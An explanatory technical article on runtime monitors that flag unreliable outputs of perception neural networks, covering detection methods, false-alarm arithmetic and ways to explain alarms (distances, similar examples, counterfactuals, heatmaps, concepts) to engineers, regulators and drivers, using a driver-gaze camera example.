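# Explaining the alarms of machine-learning monitors to engineers, regulators and users

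## What a monitor does and who needs its alarms explained

A runtime monitor is software that runs beside a trained neural network and assesses, for each input, whether the network's output is safe to rely on. When it is not, the monitor raises an alarm and another part of the system reacts. For example, a car slows down, or a landing aid hands the approach back to the pilot. Engineers add monitors because a neural network learns its task from examples instead of following a written specification, so nobody can list in advance the inputs on which it will fail. An ordinary classifier also always returns one of the classes it was trained on, so a road-sign classifier will label even a picture of an elephant as a road sign.

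Suppose a carmaker mounts a camera behind the steering wheel and trains a network to sort its images of the driver into five classes: eyes on the road, on a mirror, on the instruments, on the lap, or closed. If the output stays at "lap" or "closed" for two seconds, the car sounds a chime. The carmaker also attaches a monitor to the network. When a driver in tinted glasses turns toward a low sun, the network classifies the image as "road" and the monitor raises an alarm. The driver, the engineers who built the network and the authority that approved the car all have some interest in knowing why, but they will use the answer in very different ways.

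### A score and a threshold

Most monitors compute a score, s(x), from the input x or from the network's internal state while it processes x, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a fixed threshold τ. Here a higher score means a more suspicious input, though some methods use the opposite convention. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that tunes and compares 19 published monitors, and stresses that the same monitor flags many more or many fewer of the same images when τ changes.

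The monitor is separate from the network. It does not change the network's weights or help choose the class. In *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019), the two run in parallel, and the combined system outputs either the network's class or a warning that amounts to "do not know". Someone might therefore want either computation explained. The position of the iris might explain why the gaze network answered "road", and the glare on the glasses might explain the alarm. Either computation can also go wrong while the other works properly.

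A monitor for conventional software can often compare the software's output with the true state of the system. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that the true state is not available to a perception system at run time. If the driver's gaze direction were already known, for example, the car would not need a network to estimate it. Every perception monitor therefore measures a stand-in for error, and the kinds of monitor differ mainly in the stand-in they use.

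### The main kinds of monitor

The easiest stand-in to compute is the network's own confidence. The last step of a classifier, called softmax, turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one, and a confidence monitor raises an alarm when the largest of these numbers is too small. But a network can assign high confidence to an answer that makes no sense. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits and then gave one of them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of the pictures, it gave some digit a probability of 0.95 or more.

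Other monitors use neuron values from inside the network. Each layer produces a list of these values for an image, and those in the late layers (the features) summarize what the network has extracted. A distance monitor measures how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images, usually with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the neurons vary together. Cheng and colleagues show why this matters with a two-neuron example, in which each value can be well within its normal range while the combination lies outside anything the training data produced.

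Box abstraction, the method of Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, is simpler, and its alarms are unusually easy to explain. The builder runs the training data through the network, keeps the inputs that the network classified correctly, and records for each class the lowest and highest value of every neuron in a chosen layer. In their toy network, the layer has two neurons. For one class, the first neuron ranged from 0 to 0.04 and the second from 0.27 to 0.39, which defines a rectangle. Once the network is in use, whenever it predicts that class, the monitor checks whether the new pair of values falls inside the rectangle. The pair (0.02, 0.33) passes, but (0.02, 0.45) raises an alarm because the second neuron's value exceeds 0.39.

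For d neurons, the monitor stores 2d numbers per box and checks each neuron against its range. In experiments by Henzinger and colleagues, this took less than a millisecond per input, even with several layers monitored. A refinement groups each class's training values into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, so that the empty space between clusters does not count as normal. By construction, the monitor never rejects an input used to build it. It can still raise an alarm on a good input, either because the box is too tight and the values fall just outside it, or because the training data were too sparse and the values fall far outside. It misses a bad input when the box is large enough to include abnormal values.

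A box gives only a yes or a no, but the factor by which it would have to grow to include a new point can serve as a score. On handwritten digits, with a network trained on only five of the ten classes, enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 was enough to remove all false warnings.

Reconstruction error needs a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on familiar images tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and the copy serves as the score. This kind of monitor does not use the gaze network. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) treat this as an important distinction between monitors. They argue that if an alarm is based on the network's internal features, one cannot tell whether the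 input was strange or the network misread an ordinary one.

Other monitors check rules that people write. Safety engineers analyse the hazards, state objectives in plain language, and turn these into conditions that a machine can check. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a human. The monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser senses. Nobody knows how to write such a rule over raw camera pixels, so the rules for vision networks tend to check other things, such as whether the aircraft is within the range of positions and angles that the system was designed for, or whether the network's answers make sense over time. The gaze monitor could raise an alarm if the network's answer went from "closed" to "mirror"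 and back within a tenth of a second. When a monitor of this kind raises an alarm, the explanation is the rule that the system broke.

Unlike all of these, statistical tests for drift examine a batch of inputs rather than a single one. Such a test compares some property, such as average brightness, between last week's images and the training images, for example, and checks whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. It can reveal that winter has come or that the camera lens is clouding over, but it cannot identify the image that the network got wrong.

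No kind of monitor performs best on every kind of image. Azeem and colleagues ran their library on a digit-reading network and scored each monitor from 0 to 100 on how well it ranked unfamiliar images as more suspicious than familiar ones, with 50 equivalent to guessing. GradNorm, a monitor that uses the network's gradients, came first on images with random noise, with a score of 89. On images with inverted colors it scored 0, which means it ranked every unfamiliar image as less suspicious than the familiar ones. The Mahalanobis monitor scored 66 on the noisy images and 100 on the inverted ones.

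### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Much of the research behind these methods is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where an OOD input is one unlike the network's training data. Measuring familiarity is sensible, but the car needs a monitor that detects wrong answers. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the difference formally. If f(x) is the network's answer for an input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the network's scope is the set of inputs where f(x) = Ω(x). A perfect monitor raises an alarm on every input outside that set and on no other. This definition doesn't mention training data, so an alarm when the network was right is a false alarm, and silence when it was wrong is a missed detection, however familiar the input.

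Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions don't always coincide. Guérin and colleagues took a network that classified 93.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly and brightened the pictures step by step. Accuracy fell to 80.4% at the first step, then to 55.2%, then to 37.9%. The pictures at the first step may be out of distribution, but if a monitor flagged every one, about four in five alarms would be false, because the network still classified those pictures correctly. The network also got about 6% of the untouched photographs wrong, and a monitor that detects only unfamiliar inputs is not designed to flag those.

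They then simulated a flawless OOD detector to see how much it would help, which was possible because they knew which test images came from outside the training distribution. In the test sets most favorable to the detector, the unfamiliar images belonged to classes the network had never learned, so it could not get them right. Even there, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. On distorted images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

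Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the popular detectors cannot be made flawless. A distance monitor measures how far an input's features are from the training features, and a confidence monitor measures how unsure the network is about which of its classes to pick. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data. For example, a network trained only to tell cats from dogs has had no reason to learn what an airplane looks like. If an airplane happens to share whatever feature separates cats from dogs, the network will confidently classify it as one or the other.

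Their experiments support this. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a Mahalanobis monitor would flag dogs. It scored 53.7 on the same scale of 0 to 100, hardly better than chance. For confidence monitors on a range of larger image networks, they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, and on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. Monitors also flag familiar images by mistake. Photographs that contain several objects make a network's choice of label uncertain, even though they come from the distribution it was trained on.

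The scores can still be useful. Li and colleagues grant that the methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, and their hardest cases involve whole new classes of object, while a gaze camera will mostly record the same eyes behind different glasses. Their argument does show how to word an explanation. "The features of this image lay far from those of the training drivers" describes what the monitor computed. "This driver is unlike anyone in the training data" is an inference from that, and "the network has misread this driver" is a further inference.

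### How many alarms are true

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms when novel images are rare. Suppose that a fleet of test cars feeds the gaze network 100,000 images a day and that 1% of them, or 1,000, are novel. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the network misreads every novel image and gets the rest right. A monitor that catches 95% of the novel images and wrongly flags 5% of the others would raise 950 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones each day.

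| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel images (network wrong) | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Other images (network right) | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

Of 5,900 alarms, 950 are true, or about 16%. Most are false because ordinary images outnumber novel ones by 99 to 1, so even the small share of ordinary images that the monitor wrongly flags outnumbers the novel images it catches. If *p* is the share of images that are novel, *d* the share of novel images that the monitor catches and *a* the share of ordinary images that it wrongly flags, the proportion of true alarms is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*). This proportion falls as novel images become rarer, and if they made up 0.1% of images, fewer than 2% of alarms would be true. A stricter threshold that cut *a* to 1% and *d* to 80% would make about 45% of alarms true, but the monitor would miss 200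 novel images a day instead of 50.

The measured share of alarms that are true varies a good deal. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records which neurons switch on together and raises an alarm when a combination is new. On traffic signs it raised an alarm for 4.58% of inputs, and the network had misread the sign in 54.54% of those cases. The runway detector that Dario and colleagues studied made errors on about 20% of 2,212 simulated landing images. Three monitors together (one for flight position, one for image statistics and one using boxes) caught about half of those errors, but they also rejected good results on 31% of all images. Roughly one alarm in four was therefore true, even though errors were twenty times as common as in the gaze example. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors which reject so many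 good results are not ready for safety-critical use.

A high catch rate alone can make a monitor look much better than it is. When the same researchers added heavy noise to the runway images, the image-statistics monitor caught every error by rejecting every image.

### Three decisions

In the example of the driver in the tinted glasses, the alarm has to be useful to people who face different decisions. The engineer must decide whether to change the network, and the regulator must decide whether to accept the carmaker's argument that the car is safe. The driver has a second or two to decide whether to do anything about this alarm.

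In its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes the audience the starting point for any explanation and warns that details of a model's inner workings may help a developer but mean nothing to an end user. It sorts audiences into developers, certifying authorities, people who work with the system in operation, and people who later examine what it did. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports that the IEEE's P7001 standard has five groups, including bystanders and expert witnesses. It also cites interviews in which people moved between roles, so the three decisions matter more than the job titles.

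Suppose the gaze monitor uses boxes, and the alarm went off because neuron 212 reached 2.9 when no training image classed as "road" had taken it above 2.1. This gives the engineer a good start, because she can look up the training images with the highest values for that neuron, check whether they share a glare on the lens, and count how many of last week's alarms involved the same neuron. The count matters because a single alarm would rarely justify changing the network, but four hundred with the same cause might.

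The driver needs a message such as "Camera cannot see your eyes clearly. Attention warnings are off." This tells him that the chime will not protect him for now, and perhaps that taking off his glasses would bring it back. The message rightly leaves out neuron 212, which he can do nothing with, and nearly everything else the engineer needs, because he is driving into the sun and has little attention to spare. It also has to allow for the false-alarm rate calculated above. If five alarms in six are false and each one demands a response, he will soon stop responding.

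EASA puts certifying authorities closer to developers than to end users, since authorities and developers both want to see the inner workings in detail. EASA seems right about how much detail authorities need, but not about what the detail should cover. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors often need rigorous, formal documentation, which can conflict with the simplicity end users want and the efficiency developers want. One evening's alarm is of little use to a regulator. She needs to know how often the monitor raises false alarms and how often it misses errors, under which conditions of light and eyewear the carmaker measured this, and what the car does once an alarm sounds. She also has a particular reason to look beyond the alarms, because in the example the monitor misses 50 misread images a day, which leave no alarm to explain.

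## Explaining one alarm by distances, similar examples and counterfactuals

In the earlier example of the driver in tinted glasses, the gaze network classified his image as "road", the monitor raised an alarm, and an engineer at the carmaker now wants to know why. She could look at how far the image's features lay from the normal range, at the training images most like it, at a change to the image that would have altered the outcome, or at the pixels that raised the score. The monitor has to compute its score in milliseconds while the car is moving, but most explanations can be computed later, when she opens the log.

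### Distance from the normal range

Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, replace the box monitor's yes or no with a graded score. They group each class's training features into clusters, as before, and record the centre of each cluster and its radius in every dimension. For a new image with features *p*, a cluster with centre *c* and radii *r* gives the score

*d* = max over *i* of |*pᵢ* − *cᵢ*| / *rᵢ*

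which is the largest deviation from the centre in any dimension, measured in radii of that dimension.

Suppose the features have two dimensions and the training images for "road" form one cluster with centre (2, 5) and radii (1, 2). The image of the driver in tinted glasses lands at (2.5, 9). It lies 0.5 from the centre in the first dimension, which is half the radius, and 4 in the second, which is twice the radius. The score is therefore 2, which exceeds the starting threshold of 1, so the monitor raises an alarm. The second dimension caused the alarm, since the image was well within the cluster's range in the first.

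This explanation is faithful because it repeats the calculation that produced the alarm. It also takes little computation. The monitor does one subtraction and one division per neuron for each cluster, and the layers that Lukina and colleagues monitored had 40 to 256 neurons.

But "dimension 2 was too high" means nothing to a person. Training adjusts the neurons to whatever values help to separate the classes, so a neuron need not correspond to glare, tint or an eyelid. A dimension is often a weighted mixture of many neurons, because Lukina and colleagues usually apply principal component analysis first. They do so because it made the alarms more precise. The engineer can look up the training images with extreme values in that dimension, but she still has to guess what they share, and another engineer might guess differently. The next section covers learned concepts, which are an attempt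 to supply names that people understand.

The formula can also hide abnormal dimensions because it keeps only the largest deviation. Deviations of 1.9 and 2 give the same explanation as deviations of 0.5 and 2, although only in the first case are both dimensions abnormal. A useful log would list every dimension whose deviation is above the threshold.

When a class has several clusters, the monitor uses the smallest of their scores, so adding a cluster can change the explanation for the same image. Suppose "road" had a second cluster, with centre (6, 9) and radii (2, 1). The image deviates from this cluster by 1.75 radii in the first dimension and 0 in the second. Its score falls to 1.75, and the explanation now attributes the score to the first dimension.

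As a detector, the score did well in most tests. On handwritten digits, 81% of its alarms were true, against 60% for the box monitor and 71% for a confidence monitor. On traffic signs, the confidence monitor did better, with 75% against the score's 67%. But these networks had learned only about half of the classes they were shown, so about half of the early inputs were novel. In a car, far fewer inputs would be novel, so the share of true alarms would be much lower.

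### Similar training images

Someone who can't interpret an internal dimension can still compare photographs. *STOOD-X Methodology* (Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera, 2025) presents STOOD-X as a detector with a built-in explanation. The detector bases its alarm on the nearest training images and then shows some of them to the user.

The network would first turn the gaze image into a list of features. The monitor would then measure the cosine distance from these features to those of each training image in the predicted class, "road", and keep the 500 nearest images. Cosine distance depends on the angle between two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. The monitor would also measure how far each of these neighbours lies from its own nearest neighbours. The gaze image's distances should be similar to theirs if it is an ordinary "road" image, and should tend to be longer if it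 is not.

The monitor uses a Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test to check whether the new image's distances are longer than those in the comparison set. The test ranks all the distances together from shortest to longest and calculates the probability that chance alone would rank the new image's distances at least this high. This probability is the p-value, and the monitor raises an alarm when it falls below a chosen level. Suppose each set has three distances, and the new image's three are the longest. There are 20 ways to divide six distances between the two sets, and only one gives the new image the three longest, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Because the test uses only ranks, it doesn't require the features to follow a bell curve, unlike the usual Mahalanobis monitor.

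The second stage places the nearest training images beside the new one, picks the features most active in them, and marks where each feature appears in every picture. The engineer might see two drivers in clear glasses with the iris marked, and beside them the driver in tinted glasses with the same feature marked on a reflection. That would suggest that the network had mistaken the reflection for an iris.

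Sevillano-García and colleagues give two examples. In the first, the monitor accepted a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. The three main features fell on the fish, the head of the man holding it and the background. In the second, the monitor rejected a picture that the network had classified as a fox. The features that should have marked a fox's face and back fell on a stone in the middle of the picture, and another feature fell on stones in the background, which also appeared in the neighbours.

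Both examples are informative, but mostly about the network. The network uses a man's head to recognize a fish, which is a fault worth knowing about but no reason for an alarm, and the monitor raised none. The fox example shows why the network gave the wrong answer, but the alarm came from a comparison involving 500 neighbours, and the user sees only two of them. It seems more accurate to call the explanation a small sample of what the detector used than to call it faithful to the detector, as Sevillano-García and colleagues do.

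The "ID score" (for in-distribution) printed beside the pictures is also easy to misread. It is 52% for the tench and 2% for the supposed fox, and the paper wrongly describes it as how likely the image is to belong to the training distribution. The score is a p-value, so 2% means that an ordinary image would produce distances this long about 2% of the time. Suppose the test cars from the previous section, which see 1,000 novel images and 99,000 ordinary ones a day, used a monitor that raised an alarm at 2%. It would flag about 1,980 ordinary images, so even if it caught every novel one, about two thirds of the flagged images would be ordinary. This assumes that the p-value is accurate, which is doubtful, because the test requires independent measurements and all 500 of the new image's distances start from the same image.

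STOOD-X detects unfamiliar images about as well as its competitors. With a large transformer image network, it scored 81.9 on the 0 to 100 scale used earlier for unfamiliar images that resemble the training classes, the best of the 12 methods compared. It scored 92.2 for images that plainly differ from those classes. With an older type of network, it scored 77.7 and 85.3, behind a variant of the Mahalanobis monitor, which scored 80.6 and 87.5.

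Its computing time depends on the number of neighbours. In one test, going from 500 to 5,000 raised it from 30 seconds to 269 and improved the scores by at most one point. The monitor also has to store the features of the training images, and the explanation needs the images themselves. For a gaze network, these are photographs of people's faces, which is a good reason to keep this explanation on the engineers' computers rather than in the car.

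Sevillano-García and colleagues argue that the pictures help users judge alarms and find biases. They did not test this on users, and the interpretations of the tench and fox examples are their own.

### The distance to a different answer

A counterfactual is a small change to an input that would have changed the decision. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) uses the size of that change as the monitor's score. It builds on earlier findings that familiar images tend to lie well inside the region of their class and unfamiliar ones closer to the boundaries between classes. If a slight change would turn the network's answer from "road" into "mirror", "lap" or "closed", we have reason to doubt that answer.

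For the gaze image, the monitor would find four counterfactuals, one for each class other than "road", and average their distances from the image. It would then divide that average by the image's distance from the mean of the training data. Suppose the four distances are 3, 4, 5 and 4, which average 4, and the image lies 20 from the mean. The score is 4/20, or 0.2. An ordinary "road" image might have an average distance of 9 and lie 25 from the mean, for a score of 0.36. Low scores are suspicious, so the alarm goes off when the score is below the threshold.

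Stoica and colleagues search for these changes in embedding space, among the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, rather than among the pixels. An image has a great many pixels, and even the faster search methods take time that grows with the square of the number of values they handle. Searching in embedding space is faster, and they found that it also separates familiar from unfamiliar images better. However, a counterfactual found there is a list of numbers that nobody can view as an image.

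They search for counterfactuals in two ways. The simpler method takes the nearest training image that the network assigns to another class. The other starts from the new image and copies values from that neighbour until the class changes, which usually finds a closer counterfactual. For each set of training images where they tried both methods, the table shows the better result, with the best result among eight other detectors in brackets. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of the familiar ones.

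| Training images | Ranking score, 0 to 100 | Unfamiliar images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.5 (93.4) | 25.8% (23.8%) |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 97.1 (82.9) | 13.8% (50.5%) |
| ImageNet-200 (200 classes) | 92.6 (90.2) | 33.6% (35.0%) |

The result on CIFAR-100 is far better than the others. Stoica and colleagues suggest that having more classes gives the score more boundaries to measure. If so, a gaze network with five classes would benefit little. Results also varied widely around the averages. On ImageNet-200, 1.6% of the images from one unfamiliar collection passed, compared with 73.6% of those from another.

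Scoring an image against 100 classes took 8.7 milliseconds on a 28-core processor, and limiting the search to the 25 most likely classes cut this to 2.2 milliseconds. A method that only approximates the distance to the boundaries takes about half a millisecond, though on a graphics processor.

The method shows people training images from the predicted class and the other classes, sorted by distance. In one example, a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3. The retrieved images showed that the 8 was closer to the 2s than to the 3s but not much like either, which suggests a new kind of object. In another, the network classified an oddly written 5 as a 0, although the nearest training images were 5s. This suggests both an unusual example of a familiar class and the correct label.

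These images account for only part of the score, because they don't show the division by the distance to the mean. A score can be low because other classes are close or because the image is far from the mean, and the engineer can't tell which from the pictures. The division could also make the monitor miss some unusual images. If an image's features lay extremely far from all the training data, the nearest "mirror" image and the mean would be about equally far away, and with the simpler search method the score would approach 1. Familiar images averaged 0.32 in the CIFAR-10 test, so this very strange image would look safer than an ordinary one, although a distance monitor would catch it easily.

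### Changing the class or silencing the alarm

The counterfactuals described so far change the network's answer. Whether they also explain the alarm depends on the monitor. They partly explain it in the detector of Stoica and colleagues, where the alarm goes off when a small change to the input is enough to change the answer. A box monitor's alarm has no such link to the answer changing. If the engineer edited the image so that the driver's eyes pointed at the mirror, the network might answer "mirror", but the glare would still be on his glasses and the alarm could still go off.

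Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2026) note in *Counterfactual generation for Out-of-Distribution data* that altering an unfamiliar input to produce a counterfactual may yield another out-of-distribution input. For example, an unfamiliar image classified as "road" may become an unfamiliar image classified as "mirror", which doesn't explain the alarm. They instead propose counterfactuals that move an input between the detector's own categories.

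In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) likewise define a counterfactual as a changed version of the anomaly that the detector accepts as normal. In the notation of the previous section, they look for a nearby input x′ whose score s(x′) no longer exceeds τ, whatever class the network gives it. They generate several counterfactuals for each anomaly because it can often be made normal in more than one way. For the gaze image, one version might remove the glare and another might lighten the lenses. If either change alone stops the alarm, the engineer knows that the glare and the dark lenses triggered it in combination.

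With the distance score, this counterfactual is easy to calculate. In the worked example, lowering the second value from 9 to 7 reduces the deviation to one radius and the score to 1, which no longer exceeds the threshold. But there may be no photograph with the features (2.5, 7). Someone would then have to train a second network to generate one, and the generated picture may show changes that no camera would record.

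A counterfactual that silences the alarm therefore explains it better than one that changes the class. It can also help the driver when phrased as an instruction, such as "take off your glasses". It doesn't show that the network would then be right. Without the glare, the network might still output "road" for a driver looking at his lap. The counterfactual that changes the class shows how close the network came to a different output. There is little evidence yet on how well people use either kind, and Stoica and colleagues list the lack of user studies as a limitation of their own explanations.

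### Heatmaps of the monitor's score

Attribution methods divide a network's output among the image's pixels and display the shares as a heatmap. Engineers usually apply these methods to the class score, but to explain an alarm they have to apply them to the monitor's score.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) explained the scores of a simple monitor that inspects factory products. Its score is the pixel-by-pixel distance between a new photograph and the most similar photographs of faultless products. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backward through the calculation and splits it at each step according to each part's contribution. The method first divides the score among the photographs of faultless products, giving the nearest ones the largest shares. It then divides each share among the pixels in proportion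 to their squared differences. If the new photograph differs from a neighbour by 3 in one pixel and by 1 in another, the squares are 9 and 1, so the first pixel receives 90% of that share and the second 10%.

The same procedure would give the engineer a heatmap for "dimension 2". The distance score depends only on the largest deviation, so the procedure traces the whole score back through the second dimension to the pixels that raised it. If those pixels cover the reflection on the left lens, she can investigate the reflection as a possible cause. She still can't tell whether the monitor reacted to the reflection's brightness, its shape or the tint behind it, because a heatmap shows only where the relevant pixels are.

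The factory heatmaps mostly highlighted real defects, but part of the score came from irrelevant background. Kauffmann and colleagues then broke the score down by spatial frequency as well as by pixel, and found that the background's share came mainly from very fine detail, which is largely noise. This suggested that the monitor would fail if that detail disappeared. They tested this by shrinking the photographs with a method that produces better images but smooths such detail away. The monitor then missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%. When they blurred the monitor's input images so that it could no longer rely on fine detail, its overall performance recovered almost completely.

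The heatmaps led to a prediction that the experiment confirmed, which is strong evidence that heatmaps of a monitor's score can be useful. The experiment also shows a danger for the carmaker, since an update to the camera's software could make the gaze monitor miss errors without anyone changing the monitor. The fault may lie more in the design of such monitors than in their data. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues had already reached that conclusion in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), and suggested combining several detectors so that their weaknesses cancel out.

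In *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), a second network learns to draw a heatmap of how an unfamiliar image differs from the closest familiar one, and the monitor calculates its score from that heatmap. The engineer can then see what the alarm was based on, although the heatmap comes from a trained network and may be wrong.

Heatmaps are least reliable when people judge them by eye. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) compared heatmaps of the same small pictures of clothing from four networks, trained on clothing, on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on general photographs. The pictures were unlike the last three networks' training data, yet those networks' heatmaps often looked much like the first network's. For one basic method, the maps from the clothing and digit networks had a visual similarity of 0.70, where 1 means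 identical, but their pixel rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001.

The resemblance arises partly because the picture itself shapes the heatmap. Some methods multiply each pixel's influence by its brightness, so a black background stays blank whatever the network has learned, and the outline of the shirt appears every time. Other methods barely use the network's later layers. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in those layers with random ones, several methods produced nearly the same heatmaps as before.

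These experiments used heatmaps of the class score, so they do not directly test heatmaps of a monitor's score. But when a monitor uses the network's features, its heatmap is computed back through the same layers and could have the same weakness. A heatmap in the shape of a face with glasses is therefore weak evidence that the glasses caused the alarm. The numbers behind the heatmap may be more informative than the picture, and *GAIA* (2023) describes a detector that uses abnormalities in these numbers to recognize unfamiliar inputs. An engineer can do a simple check by covering the reflection and seeing whether the score falls. Tests of faithfulness, which a later section covers, do this systematically.

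The table compares the four methods as the engineer would use them.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Audience | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance score | Values of one layer, plus the centre and radii of each cluster | A few operations per neuron | Engineers | Blames a dimension that has no meaning for a person |
| Similar examples (STOOD-X) | Values of one layer, plus stored training features and images | Rises with the number of neighbours | Engineers and people who label images | Shows two neighbours out of 500, with a p-value that looks like a probability |
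| Counterfactuals | The last layers and stored training data, or a network that generates images | 2 to 9 milliseconds for 25 to 100 classes, more if it generates images | Engineers, and drivers if put in plain words | Changes the class but doesn't explain the alarm |
| Heatmap of the monitor's score | The network's weights and the monitor's formula | Roughly one extra pass through the network, after the alarm | Engineers checking the monitor itself | Looks convincing whatever the network has learned |

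## Explaining alarms through concepts, rules and written reasons

With the distance score, the engineer could trace the alarm about the driver in tinted glasses to "dimension 2", but she had to guess what that dimension stood for. An explanation in words would help her more. Researchers have tried to provide one by naming directions inside the network, checking the system against written rules, and having a language model write a reason. These explanations are all easy to read, but they differ considerably in how closely they match the calculation behind the alarm.

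### Translating a layer into concepts

A concept here is a feature a person can name, such as a closed eyelid, represented as a direction in the values of one layer's neurons. If the layer has three neurons, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) might stand for glare. An image patch with the values (2, 1, 5) has a glare score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the third neuron doesn't affect the score because its weight is 0.

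In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to a monitor's alarms, to their knowledge for the first time. Their method learns the directions from images instead of starting from a list of names. It takes the values at one layer of the trained network and uses them to score each patch of an image on up to 100 concepts, far fewer than the layer has neurons. A small second network then estimates the layer's original values from the concept scores alone. The trained network's later layers and the monitor run twice, once on the original values and once on the estimates.

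If the monitor's scores barely change, the concepts contain nearly everything it used. A large change means they leave out something the monitor relied on, so an explanation based on them would mislead the engineer.

Choi and colleagues measure the change with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the ranking score from the earlier comparisons on a scale of 0 to 1. It gives the probability that the monitor ranks a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. They define detection completeness as

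(best AUROC using concepts − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

where "best" means with the most successful way of rebuilding the layer. Suppose the gaze monitor has an AUROC of 0.95 on the original values and 0.86 on the rebuilt ones. Its detection completeness is 0.36/0.45, or 0.8, so the concepts preserve 80% of the monitor's advantage over guessing.

Completeness is based on the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, so a completeness of 0.8 doesn't mean the concepts explain 80% of the detector's alarms. If rebuilding raised every score by the same amount, completeness would still be 1, but many more images would cross the threshold. Training therefore also penalizes the difference between each image's scores before and after rebuilding.

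An engineer also needs concepts whose scores differ visibly between images that pass and images that raise an alarm. Choi and colleagues call this concept separability. For a single concept, it is the squared gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the total squared deviation of the scores from their own group's average. Suppose three images that pass have glare scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and three that raise an alarm have 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The squared gap is 0.25, the total squared deviation is 0.04, and the separability is 6.25. If the scores in each group were twice as spread out around the same averages, the separability would fall to about 1.6.

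### Concepts for the classifier are not enough for the monitor

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a network that recognizes 50 kinds of animal with 92% accuracy. They paired the network with five monitors: softmax confidence, ODIN, Generalized ODIN, Energy and the Mahalanobis distance. The unfamiliar images came from two collections of scenes, Places and SUN, and a collection of textures.

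An earlier method, used for comparison, learns concepts only from the classifier. Its concepts preserved almost all of the network's ability to recognize animals, with a completeness of 0.98 to 0.99, but their detection completeness for the monitors was only 0.67 to 0.77 on Places and 0.56 to 0.62 on textures. Concepts learned for both the classifier and the monitor reached a detection completeness of 0.94 to 0.97 on Places and 0.94 to 0.95 on textures.

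A likely reason is that the classifier only has to distinguish one animal from another, while the monitor also has to distinguish animals from everything else. For pictures classified as collies, the classifier's concepts were vaguely doglike, while the new ones were more specific, such as "furry dog skin". The carmaker therefore shouldn't assume that the concepts it uses to explain gaze predictions, such as the position of the iris, will also explain the alarms.

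The method needs unfamiliar images for training, and a carmaker may not have images of unfamiliar drivers. Distorted copies of the training images may be enough. With those, the concepts for the Energy monitor reached a completeness of 0.940 on Places, against 0.943 with a separate collection of photographs. But the unfamiliar scenes and textures look nothing like the familiar animals, whereas most of the gaze monitor's difficult images will still show a face. Nobody has shown that completeness stays as high for such images.

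### From a list of concepts to an explanation

To find which concepts matter most for a class, Choi and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A concept's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to detection completeness across all orders of adding the concepts. Suppose glare alone gives a completeness of 0.5 for the class "road", dark lenses alone give 0.3, and both together give 0.7. Glare adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.45. Dark lenses add 0.3 if they come first and 0.2 if they come second, so their value is 0.25.

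This ranking describes the monitor's behaviour over a whole class. To explain a single alarm, the engineer compares the image's concept scores with a profile, the average scores of familiar images that the monitor correctly let through.

In the main example, the network had classified every picture as a dolphin. The two most important concepts for the Energy monitor were "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea". Pictures that passed had scores close to the dolphin profile, and pictures that raised an alarm had very different scores. Choi and colleagues say a user can confirm that these concepts agree with human intuition. The sea seems more doubtful because it is background, and a monitor that relies on it might raise a false alarm for a dolphin in an indoor pool. An engineer would want to know about that reliance, and a heatmap over the water would have been harder to interpret.

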